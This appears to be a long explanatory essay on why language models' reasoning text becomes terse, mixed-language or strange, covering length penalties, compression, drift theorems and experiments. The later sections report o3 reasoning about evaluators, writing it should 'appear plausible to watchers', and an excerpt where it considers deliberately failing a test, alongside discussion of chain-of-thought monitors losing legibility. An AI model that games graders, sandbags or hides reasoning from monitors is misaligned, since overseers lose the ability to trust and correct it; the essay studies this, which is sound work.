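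The length penalty is also relative. If every attempt shrinks to a quarter of its length, the average correct attempt still earns 0.9, and each extra token lowers the reward four times as much as before because the standard deviation of the lengths has shrunk too. Shortening every attempt therefore doesn't reduce the penalty, and attempts stop getting shorter only when this causes too many wrong answers.

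Training with the penalty α set to 0.1 cut a 7-billion-parameter model's token use from about 4,000 to 2,800 on a set of mathematics problems and lowered its accuracy by 1%. Savings were largest on the easiest problems. Before training, the model took more than a page to work out 1 + 1. Compared with training without a penalty, an α of 0.2 saved 77% of tokens on grade-school problems and 22% on competition problems.

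R1-Zero's training method divides each score by the group's standard deviation, which can make a mild length penalty act like a strong one. If every attempt at a problem is correct, rewards differ only by length, and the division scales those differences to the same size whatever α is. When Arora and Zanette tried this method, length and accuracy both fell sharply, so they left out the division.

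A fixed price per token can do worse. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a small model that paid 0.005 for each token. On grade-school problems its answers shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, while accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. By the same formula, its average reward on those problems rose:

before: 0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4 = 0.147

after: 0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4 = 0.209

The model was reading its own text, as premise 2 requires, but the token penalty still shortened the text until the model could no longer use it. The penalty for extra tokens outweighed the benefit of keeping the text understandable.

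Researchers disagree about whether such losses are avoidable. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, cut output by over 70% with a simple length cap and still beat the accuracy of earlier shortening methods. They attribute the earlier losses to poor optimisation. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) finds that a stronger penalty lowers accuracy more for the same reduction in length, because short answers are more often right early in training but this advantage fades. The results in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) suggest that much can be cut before accuracy falls. A small model initially averaged 42.3% accuracy and 9,988 tokens across six tests. One penalty design reduced this to 2,930 tokens with 42.7% accuracy, and another to 4,367 tokens with 46.5% accuracy.

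### Whole passages go first

A model can save that much without shortening any sentences if much of its reasoning comes after it has settled on an answer. Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, measured this by interrupting Qwen3.5-9B after every 2,048 tokens of reasoning and making it answer. On a set of hard problems, 54% of the reasoning came after the answer stopped changing, and on a broader set 64% did.

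Lorup then had the model attempt each training problem four times, trained it mainly on the two shortest correct attempts, and repeated this process once. The resulting model wrote about two-thirds as many tokens on 8,983 new problems and scored 82.0%, against 82.2% before. Of the reasoning it cut, 86% had come after the answer was settled, and the reasoning before that point shrank by only 12%.

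This result comes from training on short examples, and a length penalty might have a different effect. But even if clipped wording accounts for the whole 12%, stopping sooner saved far more. That fits poorly with the prediction that articles and linking verbs are dropped first, since repeated checking of a finished answer could be dropped with the least loss. Some of the checking was still useful. When both models could continue to 80,000 tokens, the one trained on short examples solved 25 fewer of 1,276 hard problems.

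The method also had little effect on Olmo-3-7B-Think, which was already fairly terse, and shortened its output by 1% to 4%. This kind of training can only select from what the model already writes, so it does not create a shorter style.

Some experiments discourage models from using particular words. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) describes a penalty on 50 markers of hesitation or a change of direction, such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "maybe". It shortened reasoning by 12% to 23% without hurting accuracy, while penalising random tokens made almost no difference. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a penalty on words like "wait" and "hmm" in ordinary answers coincided with a drop from 7.3 such words per answer to 0.6. The rate per 1,000 characters fell less, from 0.75 to 0.21, so the answers must have become much shorter. "Wait" often opens a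 new round of checking, and a model that doesn't write it may skip that round too, which saves much more text than the word itself.

A developer can also reduce the number of tokens without changing the text. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) observes that phrases such as "Let me try" organise the reasoning but carry little information about the problem. Its method adds single tokens to the vocabulary that each stand for a whole phrase like this. The model generates one token, and the reader still sees every word.

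*Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) uses a standard file-compression program to compare reasoning text that researchers extracted from leading models. The program shrinks repetitive text the most, and it shrank GPT-6 Astra's text the least on all three sets of problems. This low redundancy doesn't establish that the model clips its grammar, because a model that writes full sentences without repeating itself would get the same result as one that drops words.

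### DeepSeek V3.2's shorthand

The LessWrong post *The unintelligibility is ours* provides clearer evidence of dropped words. It tests DeepSeek V3.2, a model trained with a length penalty, on puzzles about the order of events named after animals. Early in a reasoning text, the sentences are mostly complete, though a verb is sometimes missing. Later they become clipped. Forms of "be", such as "is" and "are", become less frequent, and more punctuation marks appear with no space after them, as in "1,2,3,4".

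Linking verbs are among the words that should go first, so this fits the prediction. The timing is harder to explain by a penalty on total length, which is the same for the tenth token as for the ten-thousandth and so doesn't favor full sentences at the start and fragments at the end. One possible explanation is that the text has established its subject by the end, as the tangram players had by the sixth round, so more of each sentence is predictable. Another is that people's working notes get scrappier as they go on, and the model learned from such notes. The post doesn't include a version of the model trained without the penalty, so its results don't show how much the penalty contributed.

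The model also abbreviates the animals' names, and here the post counts tokens.

| Full name | Tokens | Abbreviation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

None of the abbreviations uses fewer tokens than the name it replaces, and two use one more each. Even after the list is set up, a later passage takes 92 tokens with the abbreviations and 89 with the names spelled out.

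The post also cites mistyped Chinese to support its inference that V3.2 is imitating human shorthand and not building a new language. In one passage the model wrote the nonsensical 也不知到 where 也不知道 ("also don't know") was clearly meant. The last characters sound alike, and people who type Chinese phonetically easily pick the wrong one. The model doesn't use a keyboard, so it probably learned the mistake from text that someone typed in a hurry.

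This is good evidence about where the wording came from, but weaker evidence about why training kept it. The comparison of 92 tokens with 89 changes only the names and keeps the clipped sentences around them, so it tests the abbreviations but not the style. For example, the invented sentence "The dog event is before the cat event" takes eight tokens at one token a word. "Dg before Ct" takes four, even with the extra token for "Dg". "Dog before cat" would take only three, but the reward applies to a whole attempt, and an attempt in note style can use far fewer tokens than one in full prose even if some of its abbreviations add tokens.

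Enough training should remove "Dg", because the same style uses fewer tokens without it. But the incentive is tiny. At the penalty rate in Arora and Zanette's example, three tokens change the reward by only 0.00015, which is easily hidden by the much larger difference in reward between a right answer and a wrong one. The length penalty may well have favored the style overall, with details such as "Dg" coming from imitation.

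An exploratory experiment suggests that a terse style can also save tokens later in a task. In *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026), researchers rewrote ten records of a DeepSeek model's earlier reasoning in several styles before the model continued the task.

| Style of the rewritten record | Change in later reasoning |
|---|---|
| Relaxed prose | −24.5% |
| Compact full sentences | −27.0% |
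| Telegraphic | −30.1% |
| Ultra-telegraphic | −37.4% |

The model completed the task every time, so an abbreviation that adds a token could still shorten the text overall if it helps to keep the rest short. But the sample is small, and two of the three differences between neighbouring styles could be due to chance. Relaxed prose already achieved roughly two-thirds of the largest reduction in length, so clipping the grammar was not the main cause.

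Models trained on another model's reasoning text can pick up its length as well as its wording. *Learning to Reason* (2025) trained medium-sized models on reasoning text from either DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss. The two groups of trained models reached similar accuracy in mathematics but differed in how much they wrote.

### Mixed languages

V3.2 sometimes uses Chinese words in its English reasoning, such as 至少 for "at least", although DeepSeek rewarded it for keeping to one language. According to figures quoted by a commenter on the post, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 0.55% of its reasoning tokens in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context.

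Mixing is more common when the user writes in a language other than English or Chinese. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on questions in 15 languages. Given prompts in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese, the models often switched to English or Chinese while reasoning, then answered in the user's language. Mixing increased with difficulty. On the paper's index, where 0 means a single language throughout, one model scored 0.11 on elementary mathematics, 0.32 at high-school level and 0.39 at college level.

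Wang and colleagues tested whether mixing languages helps by blocking all tokens outside a chosen script while models reasoned about logic puzzles. Restricting reasoning to the Latin alphabet raised accuracy on Hindi puzzles by 44% to 115%, depending on the model, while restricting it to Hindi's own script gave the worst results. But accuracy on English puzzles fell when models had to reason in Chinese characters, and allowing both scripts was no better than allowing only the better one. The benefit seems to come from using a language the model knows well rather than from alternating between two.

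The researchers also checked which script the intermediate result at each layer of the models was closest to. For Hindi prompts in one model, Latin script dominated until the last layers. Across the difficulty levels, use of the scripts inside the models and in the written text rose and fell together, but this comparison has only seven points, one for each level.

Reinforcement learning can by itself change the language a model reasons in. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that was trained on grade-school problems in Ukrainian and rewarded for correct answers. At first, most of the words in its reasoning were Ukrainian. By the end, only 0.3% were, and accuracy had risen by 17 points to 70.9%. Most of the change happened between steps 100 and 250. The model had occasionally reasoned in English, and training made this more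 likely because those attempts succeeded more often.

Whether a model switches languages depends on the problems and on what the model already knows. The same Llama model kept to Chinese and Japanese when it trained in those languages. A Qwen model that trained on easy Korean problems still wrote 94% of its words in Korean. After harder problems were added, that share fell to 14.5%, while accuracy on a harder test rose from 27.1% to 46.7%.

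This is what one would expect if reinforcement learning finds the nearest habit that works. Within a few hundred steps, the wording changed almost completely, into the human language the model knew best. The training did not reward brevity. A length penalty would further disadvantage a language that takes more tokens than English. The result is easier for an English-speaking monitor to read but opaque to the Ukrainian user. A translator can fix that, but could not make "Hyacinth lantern" understandable.

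People who speak two languages also mix them, which linguists call code-switching. They do it mostly with others who know both, as the girl near Santander did with her parents, and stop when the listener knows only one. A model's return to the user's language for its answer looks like the same adjustment, but training examples and rewards that cover only the answer would also produce it. A closer human parallel is private arithmetic, since many bilingual people keep counting in the language in which they learned to count, whoever they are with.

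### Compression on request

All of this text is still close to something people write. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how far a model can depart from human writing when a prompt tells it not to write for people. They asked for the shortest possible version of a document, addressed to another language model, in any mixture of languages, symbols and emoji, and called the result BabelTele. In one example, a long Chinese court judgment becomes a page of lines such as "Δ1 lend qual=>Joint liab", where Δ1 is a property company that lent out its qualifications and so shares liability.

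University students answered questions about BabelTele texts less accurately than questions about the originals, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro remained accurate. The BabelTele texts were also very unlike ordinary prose. One language model's perplexity was 9.6 on the originals, 11.3 on plain summaries and 176.6 on BabelTele. Models can therefore use text that is improbable to them and harder for people to follow, which weakens the hope that pretraining on human writing will by itself keep reasoning text readable.

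In a test of memory for long conversations, BabelTele gave up readability for only a small gain in accuracy over plain summaries. The original records took about 2,820 tokens per question and gave 64.8% accuracy, plain summaries took 1,366 and gave 61.1%, and BabelTele took 1,382 and gave 62.5%. BabelTele's advantage grew when the compression was more severe, but so did its drawbacks. On questions about long stories, a DeepSeek model reading its own BabelTele dropped from 94.4% to 78.5% and needed two and a half times as many reasoning tokens to answer. A model may therefore use the tokens it saves in its notes to work out what the notes mean.

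Models from other companies can also read BabelTele without any training. Claude scored 94.4% on texts that GPT-5.4 had compressed and 94.9% on the originals, though every model scored much lower on texts that Kimi had compressed. The symbols come from human shorthand, such as the π and Δ that American law students write for plaintiff and defendant. A lawyer who read both Chinese and English could probably follow much of the judgment. The students may have had difficulty reading BabelTele largely because few people know so many kinds of shorthand.

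These models were told to write unreadable text, and they used it to store information that already existed. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether a model can work through a new problem in BabelTele, or whether a length penalty would lead a model to start using it.

### Claudish

Clipped wording also appears in what models write for users. People have nicknamed one version "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes it as very concise statements about complicated relationships, written in compact technical vocabulary such as "gated on" and "load-bearing". The terms already exist, but Claude combines them from more fields than any one reader is likely to know. Brevity explains only part of the word choice, since "load-bearing" is longer than "essential".

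A user writing on slhck.info (2026) complains that Claude produces compressed half-sentences with nouns as adjectives, such as "Cap the study-lifecycle handlers so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link". This sentence has its subject, its verbs and all its articles. It is hard to read because it packs nouns together in phrases like "study-lifecycle handlers", and because only someone working on that software knows what the deep-link is. The user sees such sentences more often after Claude has spent a long time reasoning or using tools on its own. That would be consistent with habits from reasoning text carrying over into answers, but it is one person's impression, and a long session also gives Claude more project-specific names to use.

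Regular readers learn the style. Deng built a translator for newcomers, and now catches himself calling things "byte-identical". But missing context can confuse readers even when every word is ordinary English. slhck.info also describes asking Claude to revise a report and getting back a version with a heading about a "misstated" cause, although the document never included the original statement. A reader who hadn't seen the first version would need that statement to understand the heading.

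## Whether reward for correct answers lets wording drift

Reasoning text can change without any length penalty, as it did when the Llama model moved from Ukrainian to English. The drift argument goes further and claims that the wording could end up anywhere if the reward ignores it. Sullivan and Koller (October 2026) formalize this argument in three theorems and test a related hypothesis on small models.

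Their assumption about the reward is realistic. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes that the prominent published training methods mainly reward the outcome. R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, were both rewarded largely for reasoning that led to a correct answer.

### A measure of drift

Sullivan and Koller measure drift from human language. For a problem x, let P(z, y | x) be the probability that people would write the reasoning text z and the answer y, and let π(z, y | x) be the probability that the model would. The model's drift is

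drift(π) = E_x [ Σ P(z, y | x) × ln( P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ) ]

The sum covers every possible pair of text and answer, and E_x is the average over problems. The quantity in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from human language to the model. It is the average extra surprisal of people's writing for a reader who expects the model's. It is zero if the model writes and answers exactly as people do, and it has no upper limit. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A solution that people write one time in ten and the model writes one time in a thousand contributes 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46 nats.

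### The three theorems

**Reinforcement learning on answers allows unlimited drift.** The proof mixes the starting model with an ideal one that always writes the same text and then gives the right answer. The reward depends only on the answer, so it never falls below its starting level as the ideal model's share grows. The mixture produces every other text less often, but people still write those texts, so drift grows by roughly 2.3 nats each time the mixture's probability of producing them falls tenfold.

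The fixed text in Sullivan and Koller's proof is the one that people are least likely to write. A model can therefore drift ever closer to the least human wording possible without losing any reward. But the measure would also give infinite drift if the fixed text were the solution that people are most likely to write, because all the other human texts would still become rarer. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a similar problem with entropy, a measure of how varied a model's output is. Entropy may fall because the model makes fewer errors, has dropped redundant phrases, or has lost valuable ways of solving problems.

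**Supervised fine-tuning limits drift.** This training lowers the model's surprisal at the example texts, and the theorem assumes that this surprisal never rises between saved versions of the model. Under that assumption, the model can move only a limited distance from the examples, and therefore from human language. Its maximum distance from human language depends on how far the examples are from human language and how far the model was from the examples at the start.

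The limit can still be too high to matter. It includes the largest ratio, across all possible texts, of a text's probability in human language to its probability in the training data. If some text is a million times more probable in human language than in the training data, the limit is at least about a million nats. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a supervised run may drift further than a reinforcement run on the same task, because the theorems compare only worst cases.

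**Any cap on drift also limits reward.** For any finite cap, some model above it earns a higher expected reward than the best model below it. The proof again uses a model that is always right. Its drift is infinite because it never gives the wrong answers that people sometimes give. Mixing a little of the always-right model into the best one below the cap raises the expected reward, so the mixture must exceed the cap.

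Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers who use reinforcement learning to advance the most capable models must accept increasing drift. They also suggest that developers can't make reasoning text easier to monitor during such training without harming performance.

### When better answers count as drift

That conclusion goes beyond the theorem, because the measure includes the answer as well as the reasoning. Drift is the sum of two parts:

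drift = divergence in wording + average divergence in answers given the same wording

Suppose a model writes exactly the same reasoning texts as people, equally often, so that the wording part is zero. After any of these texts, people answer correctly with probability 0.6 and the model with probability 0.99. If the wrong answers are distributed in the same way for both, the drift is

0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.99) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.01) ≈ 1.18 nats

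At an accuracy of 0.999, the drift is about 2.09 nats. Each further tenfold reduction in errors adds about 0.92 nats, and at perfect accuracy the drift is infinite. Someone reading only the reasoning text would notice no difference between the model and a person.

The proof of the third theorem uses only this difference in answers. It assumes nothing about wording, so the theorem applies even to a model that reasons in exactly the words people use. The theorem therefore does not show that wording must become unreadable as accuracy improves.

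Sullivan and Koller's reply concerns reinterpreted reasoning, in which a model may keep human wording but draw a different answer from it than people would. The words then no longer work for the model as they do for people. This resembles the semantic drift researchers found in networks trained to communicate, and a measure of wording alone would miss it.

The reply is convincing for some cases. If the total in a text is 15 and the model then answers 16, a person can't rely on the text to explain the answer. But people also reach wrong answers from sound reasoning, by miscopying a number or getting the last sum wrong, and a model that avoids such errors has not reinterpreted its text. A model can also improve by no longer writing texts with mistakes. The measure counts this as drift in wording, even though it probably makes the reasoning easier to follow.

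The direction of the KL divergence matters too. Sullivan and Koller average over what people write, so their measure is sensitive to human texts that the model has stopped writing. The reverse divergence averages over what the model writes, so it is sensitive to texts that people would rarely write. The table compares the two divergences for invented models, assuming as before that people are right 60% of the time.

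| Model | Human language to model | Model to human language |
|---|---|---|
| Human wording, right 99% of the time | 1.18 nats | 0.46 nats |
| Human wording, always right | Infinite | 0.51 nats |
| Human text and answers half the time, otherwise nonsense that people write once in a billion times | 0.69 nats | 9.7 nats |

By Sullivan and Koller's measure, the model that writes nonsense half the time has drifted less than the one that uses human wording and is right 99% of the time. The reverse measure gives the opposite ranking, and under it perfect accuracy counts as only a small departure.

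In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove a result about reverse KL divergence that applies here, although they measure distance from the starting model rather than from human language. Among all models that always answer correctly, the closest is the one that keeps only the starting model's correct attempts, in their original proportions. Its divergence is −ln p, where p is the starting model's probability of answering correctly. For p = 0.6 this is 0.51 nats, so a cap at or above that level would not reduce the reward.

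A cap might still reduce reward on some tasks in practice. Sullivan and Koller say they have not established how much drift a task requires for an acceptable reward, and their experiments do not test the third theorem. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites one relevant result, in which a small model rewarded only for accuracy stopped keeping to the intended language altogether. Adding a reward for consistency fixed this without reducing accuracy. That reward constrained the choice of language, which is easier to check than whether words keep their usual meaning.

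### How far training usually moves a model

The theorems describe possible outcomes of training rather than usual ones. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so an update mostly shifts probability among texts it already writes. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, this process leads to the always-correct model closest to the starting one. Neural networks do not fully meet those conditions, so for them the result describes a tendency.

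Their experiments support it. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, rewarding only success and adding no penalty for departing from the starting model. At similar accuracy, reinforcement learning left the model much closer to its starting point than supervised fine-tuning did. They measured divergence in the same direction as Sullivan and Koller do, but from the starting model.

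Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether learning from wrong attempts, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning doesn't do, caused the difference. A model trained only on its own correct attempts stayed close to the starting model, while one trained on right and wrong answers from elsewhere moved further away. The difference evidently came from whether the model learned from its own writing.

*Retaining by Doing* finds that Llama and Qwen models also keep more of their earlier abilities under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examines individual token positions and finds that reinforcement learning left next-token probabilities almost unchanged at more than 80% of them in many cases, and at more than 98% in some. Supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at many more positions. The few changes made by reinforcement learning can still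 matter, because one different token may change the rest of the text.

The two comparisons have different starting points, which is why these results seem to conflict with the second theorem. Supervised fine-tuning moves a model towards its training examples. In Shenfeld and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the examples were solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and training on them moved Qwen away from its own habits. If people write the examples, fine-tuning brings the model closer to human language, even if it moves far from where it started.

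Sullivan and Koller expect reinforcement learning to change a model more when the task is new to it. The model then has to find new ways of reasoning, and they suggest that new wording arises as a side effect.

### Guessing the answer from part of the text

To test this, Sullivan and Koller trained three small pretrained models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with worked solutions written by people. Llama and Gemma had about 1 billion parameters each, and Qwen had 1.5 billion. Because the models were weak, an easy dataset could stand in for a difficult new task. They trained each model five times with reinforcement learning and five times with supervised fine-tuning, each time with a different random seed, which determines the chance choices made during training.

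Nobody can calculate the KL divergence from human language directly, because that would require knowing the probability of everything people might write. The researchers measured legibility instead, using a test based partly on *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*.

1. The trained model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. The researchers cut the reasoning at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length.
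3. Three other small models, which earlier training had taught to follow instructions, read each fragment without seeing the problem.
4. Each reader guesses the answer that the first model gave, whether or not that answer was right.

In the paper's example, the steps are to calculate that Sarah spends $12 on notebooks and $4 on pens, then add these to get $16. The 16 is easy to predict once a reader has seen more than about 60% of the text.

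The legibility differences in the table are areas between the curves for the two training methods. A negative number means the text was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, first answer | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Accuracy before training, last answer | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
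| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility difference, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility difference, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |

Accuracy before training has two rows because the untrained models did not stop after answering. They invented more problems and answered those too, but the reward depended on the last answer. Qwen's first answer was often right, so it could improve a great deal just by stopping there. The two rows count separate cases and add up to 61% for Qwen. Sullivan and Koller estimate that learning to stop accounted for about two-thirds of Qwen's gain. Llama and Gemma started from combined totals of only 8% and 3%, so they had to learn much more.

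The pattern fits the hypothesis that new tasks cause drift. Sullivan and Koller attribute the smaller gap in Gemma to how rarely it succeeded. Training had little to reinforce, so the model's parameters probably changed less.

But there are only three models, and Qwen was much better at mathematics from the start, which makes its texts easier to predict for reasons unrelated to wording. If a weak model writes "12 + 4 =" and then 15, a competent reader will wrongly predict 16. Comparing versions with similar accuracy removes only part of this problem, because two models can make the same number of mistakes but of different kinds.

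The reported differences are between two training methods, not between a model before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to write standard worked solutions, a style the readers had probably seen often. Part of the gap could therefore exist because supervised fine-tuning made the text clearer, not because reinforcement learning made it stranger.

The drift is visible in sample texts that Llama produced after reinforcement learning. In one, it wrote "2 - 25 = 23" to calculate how many jewels someone has with 2 fewer than Aaron's 25. In another, about dog grooming, it called the price of the grooming "the cost of the dog" until the last sentence. Both answers were correct, and a charitable reader can follow both texts. Compared with the supervised model's solutions to the same problems, the grooming text was clearly longer and the jewel text was about as long, so brevity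 doesn't explain these changes.

The models' answers depended on the content of their reasoning, not only on its length. In one of the Llama reinforcement runs, replacing the reasoning with text of similar length from another problem lowered the probability of the original answer by 0.69 on average.

Sullivan and Koller describe the drift in their models as milder than in some of the most capable models. They used one dataset because they found no other that had worked solutions and that all three models could learn by both methods. Legibility is also only a proxy for drift as they define it. A model that always wrote the most typical human solution would have infinite drift but would probably be very easy to read, so the experiment is better evidence about readability than about the theorems.

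### Separate runs

Sullivan and Koller then replaced the outside readers with the other four runs of the same model and training method. This comes close to testing the earlier prediction that separate runs would develop different habits if wording were free to drift. Llama runs trained by reinforcement learning were harder for one another to follow than the supervised runs, by −0.17 for the best versions and −0.15 at similar accuracy. The same was true of Gemma, with differences of −0.09 and −0.14. Qwen's reinforcement learning runs were easier for one another to follow than its supervised runs, with differences of +0.56 and +0.39.

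They infer that each Llama and Gemma run drifted in its own direction, and warn that even a model trained on the same data may not be a reliable monitor. The result supports the prediction, but the test also depends on how well the trained models can read. The reinforcement-trained Qwen models were the most accurate and probably the best at completing a calculation. The supervised runs had a different advantage because they had all learned to imitate the same solutions.

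Linguists face a similar problem when they try to explain why one form replaces another. *Evolutionary forces in language change* (Ahern, 2016) distinguishes drift from selection. Drift arises from chance in transmission and needs no difference between the forms, while selection occurs when one form has an advantage. Tests against a model of pure chance ruled out drift for some historical changes but not for others. With language models, researchers can repeat training with different random seeds.

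Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. The model could write "the book the professor wrote" or "the book that the professor wrote", and either counted as correct. They ran the training with three seeds at each of several length penalties.

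With no length penalty and no penalty for departing from the starting model, the runs' final preference for the shorter form, which leaves out "that", ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the seed. With any length penalty, all the runs ended up almost always preferring the shorter form. As the comparison with human language predicted, the runs diverged under free variation and converged under a shared penalty. This preference for the shorter form also spread to phrases that were not in the training data, such as "sure the door was locked".

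A penalty for departing from the starting model should keep such free variation from drifting. In Clark and colleagues' formula, the ideal balance between two forms of equal length is the same as before training. If one form is a token shorter, training multiplies its odds by e^(λ/β), where λ is the length penalty per token and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. With β at 0.04, a shorter form used half the time before training would be used about 56% of the time if λ is 0.01, and about 92% of the time if λ is 0.1.

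The sentences in this experiment were the model's answers, not reasoning text, and a program checked that they were grammatical and described the right event. The runs could therefore end up with opposite habits without their sentences becoming hard to read.

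## Words that changed meaning in reasoning models

The small models that Sullivan and Koller trained picked up mildly odd phrases, such as "the cost of the dog" for the price of grooming it. The reasoning text of OpenAI's o3 is much stranger. It contains familiar words with new meanings, words repeated for no apparent reason, and whole passages that nobody can interpret. These features pose different problems for outside readers, though people often discuss them together. A reader can learn a new meaning or skip a repeated word, but can do little with a passage that nobody can interpret.

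### "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "Redwood"

Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI tracked how o3 used several words during part of its training. Their March 2026 post for OpenAI covers a period of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. During this period, o3 reasoned more and more about who might be grading or monitoring it, and began to use unexpected words for them.

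Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in five tests, most of which gave the model a reason to deceive someone. They distinguished uses that referred to something in the test's story from uses that referred to something outside it. In a story about a game, "scoreboard" could refer to the display of the players' points or, outside the story, to whatever scores the model. o3 rarely used the words at first, but it used them more often as training went on, and more of the uses referred to something outside the story.

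The changing share of uses is better evidence of a new meaning than the rising frequency, which could just reflect o3 reasoning about graders more. Longer texts don't explain the increase in reasoning about graders, since in a test about falsifying logs, o3 reasoned about oversight more often while its texts stayed about the same length.

o3 also seems to use "Redwood", from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. Across the five tests, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, had noticed GPT-5 attributing a test to Redwood and took this for a mistake. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think it may not have been a mistake, given how broadly o3 seems to use the name.

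Words in human languages change in similar ways. Some broaden. "Dog" once meant one kind of dog and now means all of them, and in Britain the brand name "Hoover" came to mean any vacuum cleaner. "Redwood" seems to have broadened too. Other words shift by metonymy, taking on the meaning of something connected with their usual meaning. "Board" first meant a plank, then a table, and then the people who meet around one. If o3 writes "scoreboard" for whatever awards the score, that is also metonymy. "Watchers" narrowed, as "deer" did when it stopped meaning any animal.

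A reader can often guess meanings like these. For example, 1a3orn quotes o3's remark "But we also want to appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests", which is clear at first reading. "Redwood" is easier to misread, because a reader who takes it literally will conclude that the model thinks a particular organisation wrote the test. A doctor who reads "MS" on an unfamiliar ward can be just as confidently wrong. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find these words, because each looks ordinary in its sentence.

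o3 also uses "Myself" with a capital letter, as in "But Myself (analysis channel) is internal". In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug* (August 2026), Schoen said that it seems to mean this particular instance of the model. Irish English has a loose parallel in "himself" for the master of the house. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist first had a similar idea about "Myself" but became less sure, because in most of the sensible examples "I" or "we" would have done as well.

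None of these changes obviously shortens the text. "Scoreboard" and "aggregator" are longer than "grader", and "Redwood" is no shorter than "a test". The shortening argument therefore explains little about these changes, while the drift argument predicts roughly this pattern. The evidence is still narrow, because it comes from one model and the researchers chose the words after reading its texts.

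### "Disclaim illusions"

The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes an earlier study, from 2025, in which Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI compared the words in reasoning text with those in general web text. "Illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" were far more common in the reasoning text. On science questions, o3 wrote "marinade" 8,344 times as often as people do, and the highest ratio for "overshadow" was about 60,000 to 1.

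Ratios like these partly reflect how rare the words are elsewhere. If web writers use "marinade" once in ten million words, a model that uses it 8,344 times as often would use it about once in 1,200 words, or several times in a long text.

Some of o3's words had fairly steady meanings. "Watchers" often meant human overseers, and "fudge" and "cunning" were associated with breaking rules. "Illusions" and "overshadow" had no such steady meanings, and often appeared in phrases like "disclaim illusions". *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview with Schoen, estimates that about a third of the uses of such words are close to the ordinary meaning and the rest are too vague to interpret.

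A vague word can still serve a function in a sentence. The forum version of the 2026 post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* includes an excerpt in which o3 considers failing a test on purpose. Partway through an otherwise clear argument, o3 writes "But overshadow parted illusions:" and then raises a counterargument. A reader could replace the phrase with "however" without losing any meaning.

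The purpose of the longer repetitions is much harder to identify. A passage that 1a3orn quotes contains "overshadows", "illusion" and "disclaim" more than ten times. GPT-5 similarly repeats punctuation. A commenter on 1a3orn's post noticed that METR's excerpts contained blocks of dots, nearly all exactly 16 dots long. The commenter concluded that the model was not using the dots to count anything, unless it did so in text that METR had cut for brevity.

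nostalgebraist tried asking o3 what the words meant. The prompt gave it the phrase "marinade parted illusions overshadow vantage purposely Myself disclaim" and told it to think until it had worked the phrase out. o3 counted letters, looked for acrostics and tried simple ciphers. Then it fell into writing the same words itself, repeating one 14-word sequence 14 times, and went back to the puzzle without ever connecting the two.

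If "illusions" were part of a private language, we would expect the model to recognise it. Schoen objects that a model might use words in its reasoning that it can't explain when they appear in a question, because it has learned to treat reasoning and questions differently. This is a fair objection to most such tests, and people also use grammatical rules they can't state. It is weaker here because the puzzle-solving and the repetition happened in the same reasoning text.

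Reinforcement learning may not have caused most of the repetition. After publishing the 2025 study, Schoen gained access to versions of o3 from before its safety training. These versions used "Myself" and "Redwood" freely, but repetitive strings like "disclaim disclaim illusions" were much rarer. Schoen had attributed these strings to reinforcement learning but now attributes them mainly to the safety training, which included supervised fine-tuning on reasoning text that referred to written safety rules.

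The finding seems to conflict with the idea that imitation keeps a model's language human. Imitation can do this only if the examples are in ordinary language, and OpenAI has not released them. If an earlier model wrote the examples, they may already have contained the odd words. Schoen could publish only a few of the earlier texts, so outsiders can't check how much the repetition increased.

### Passages nobody can interpret

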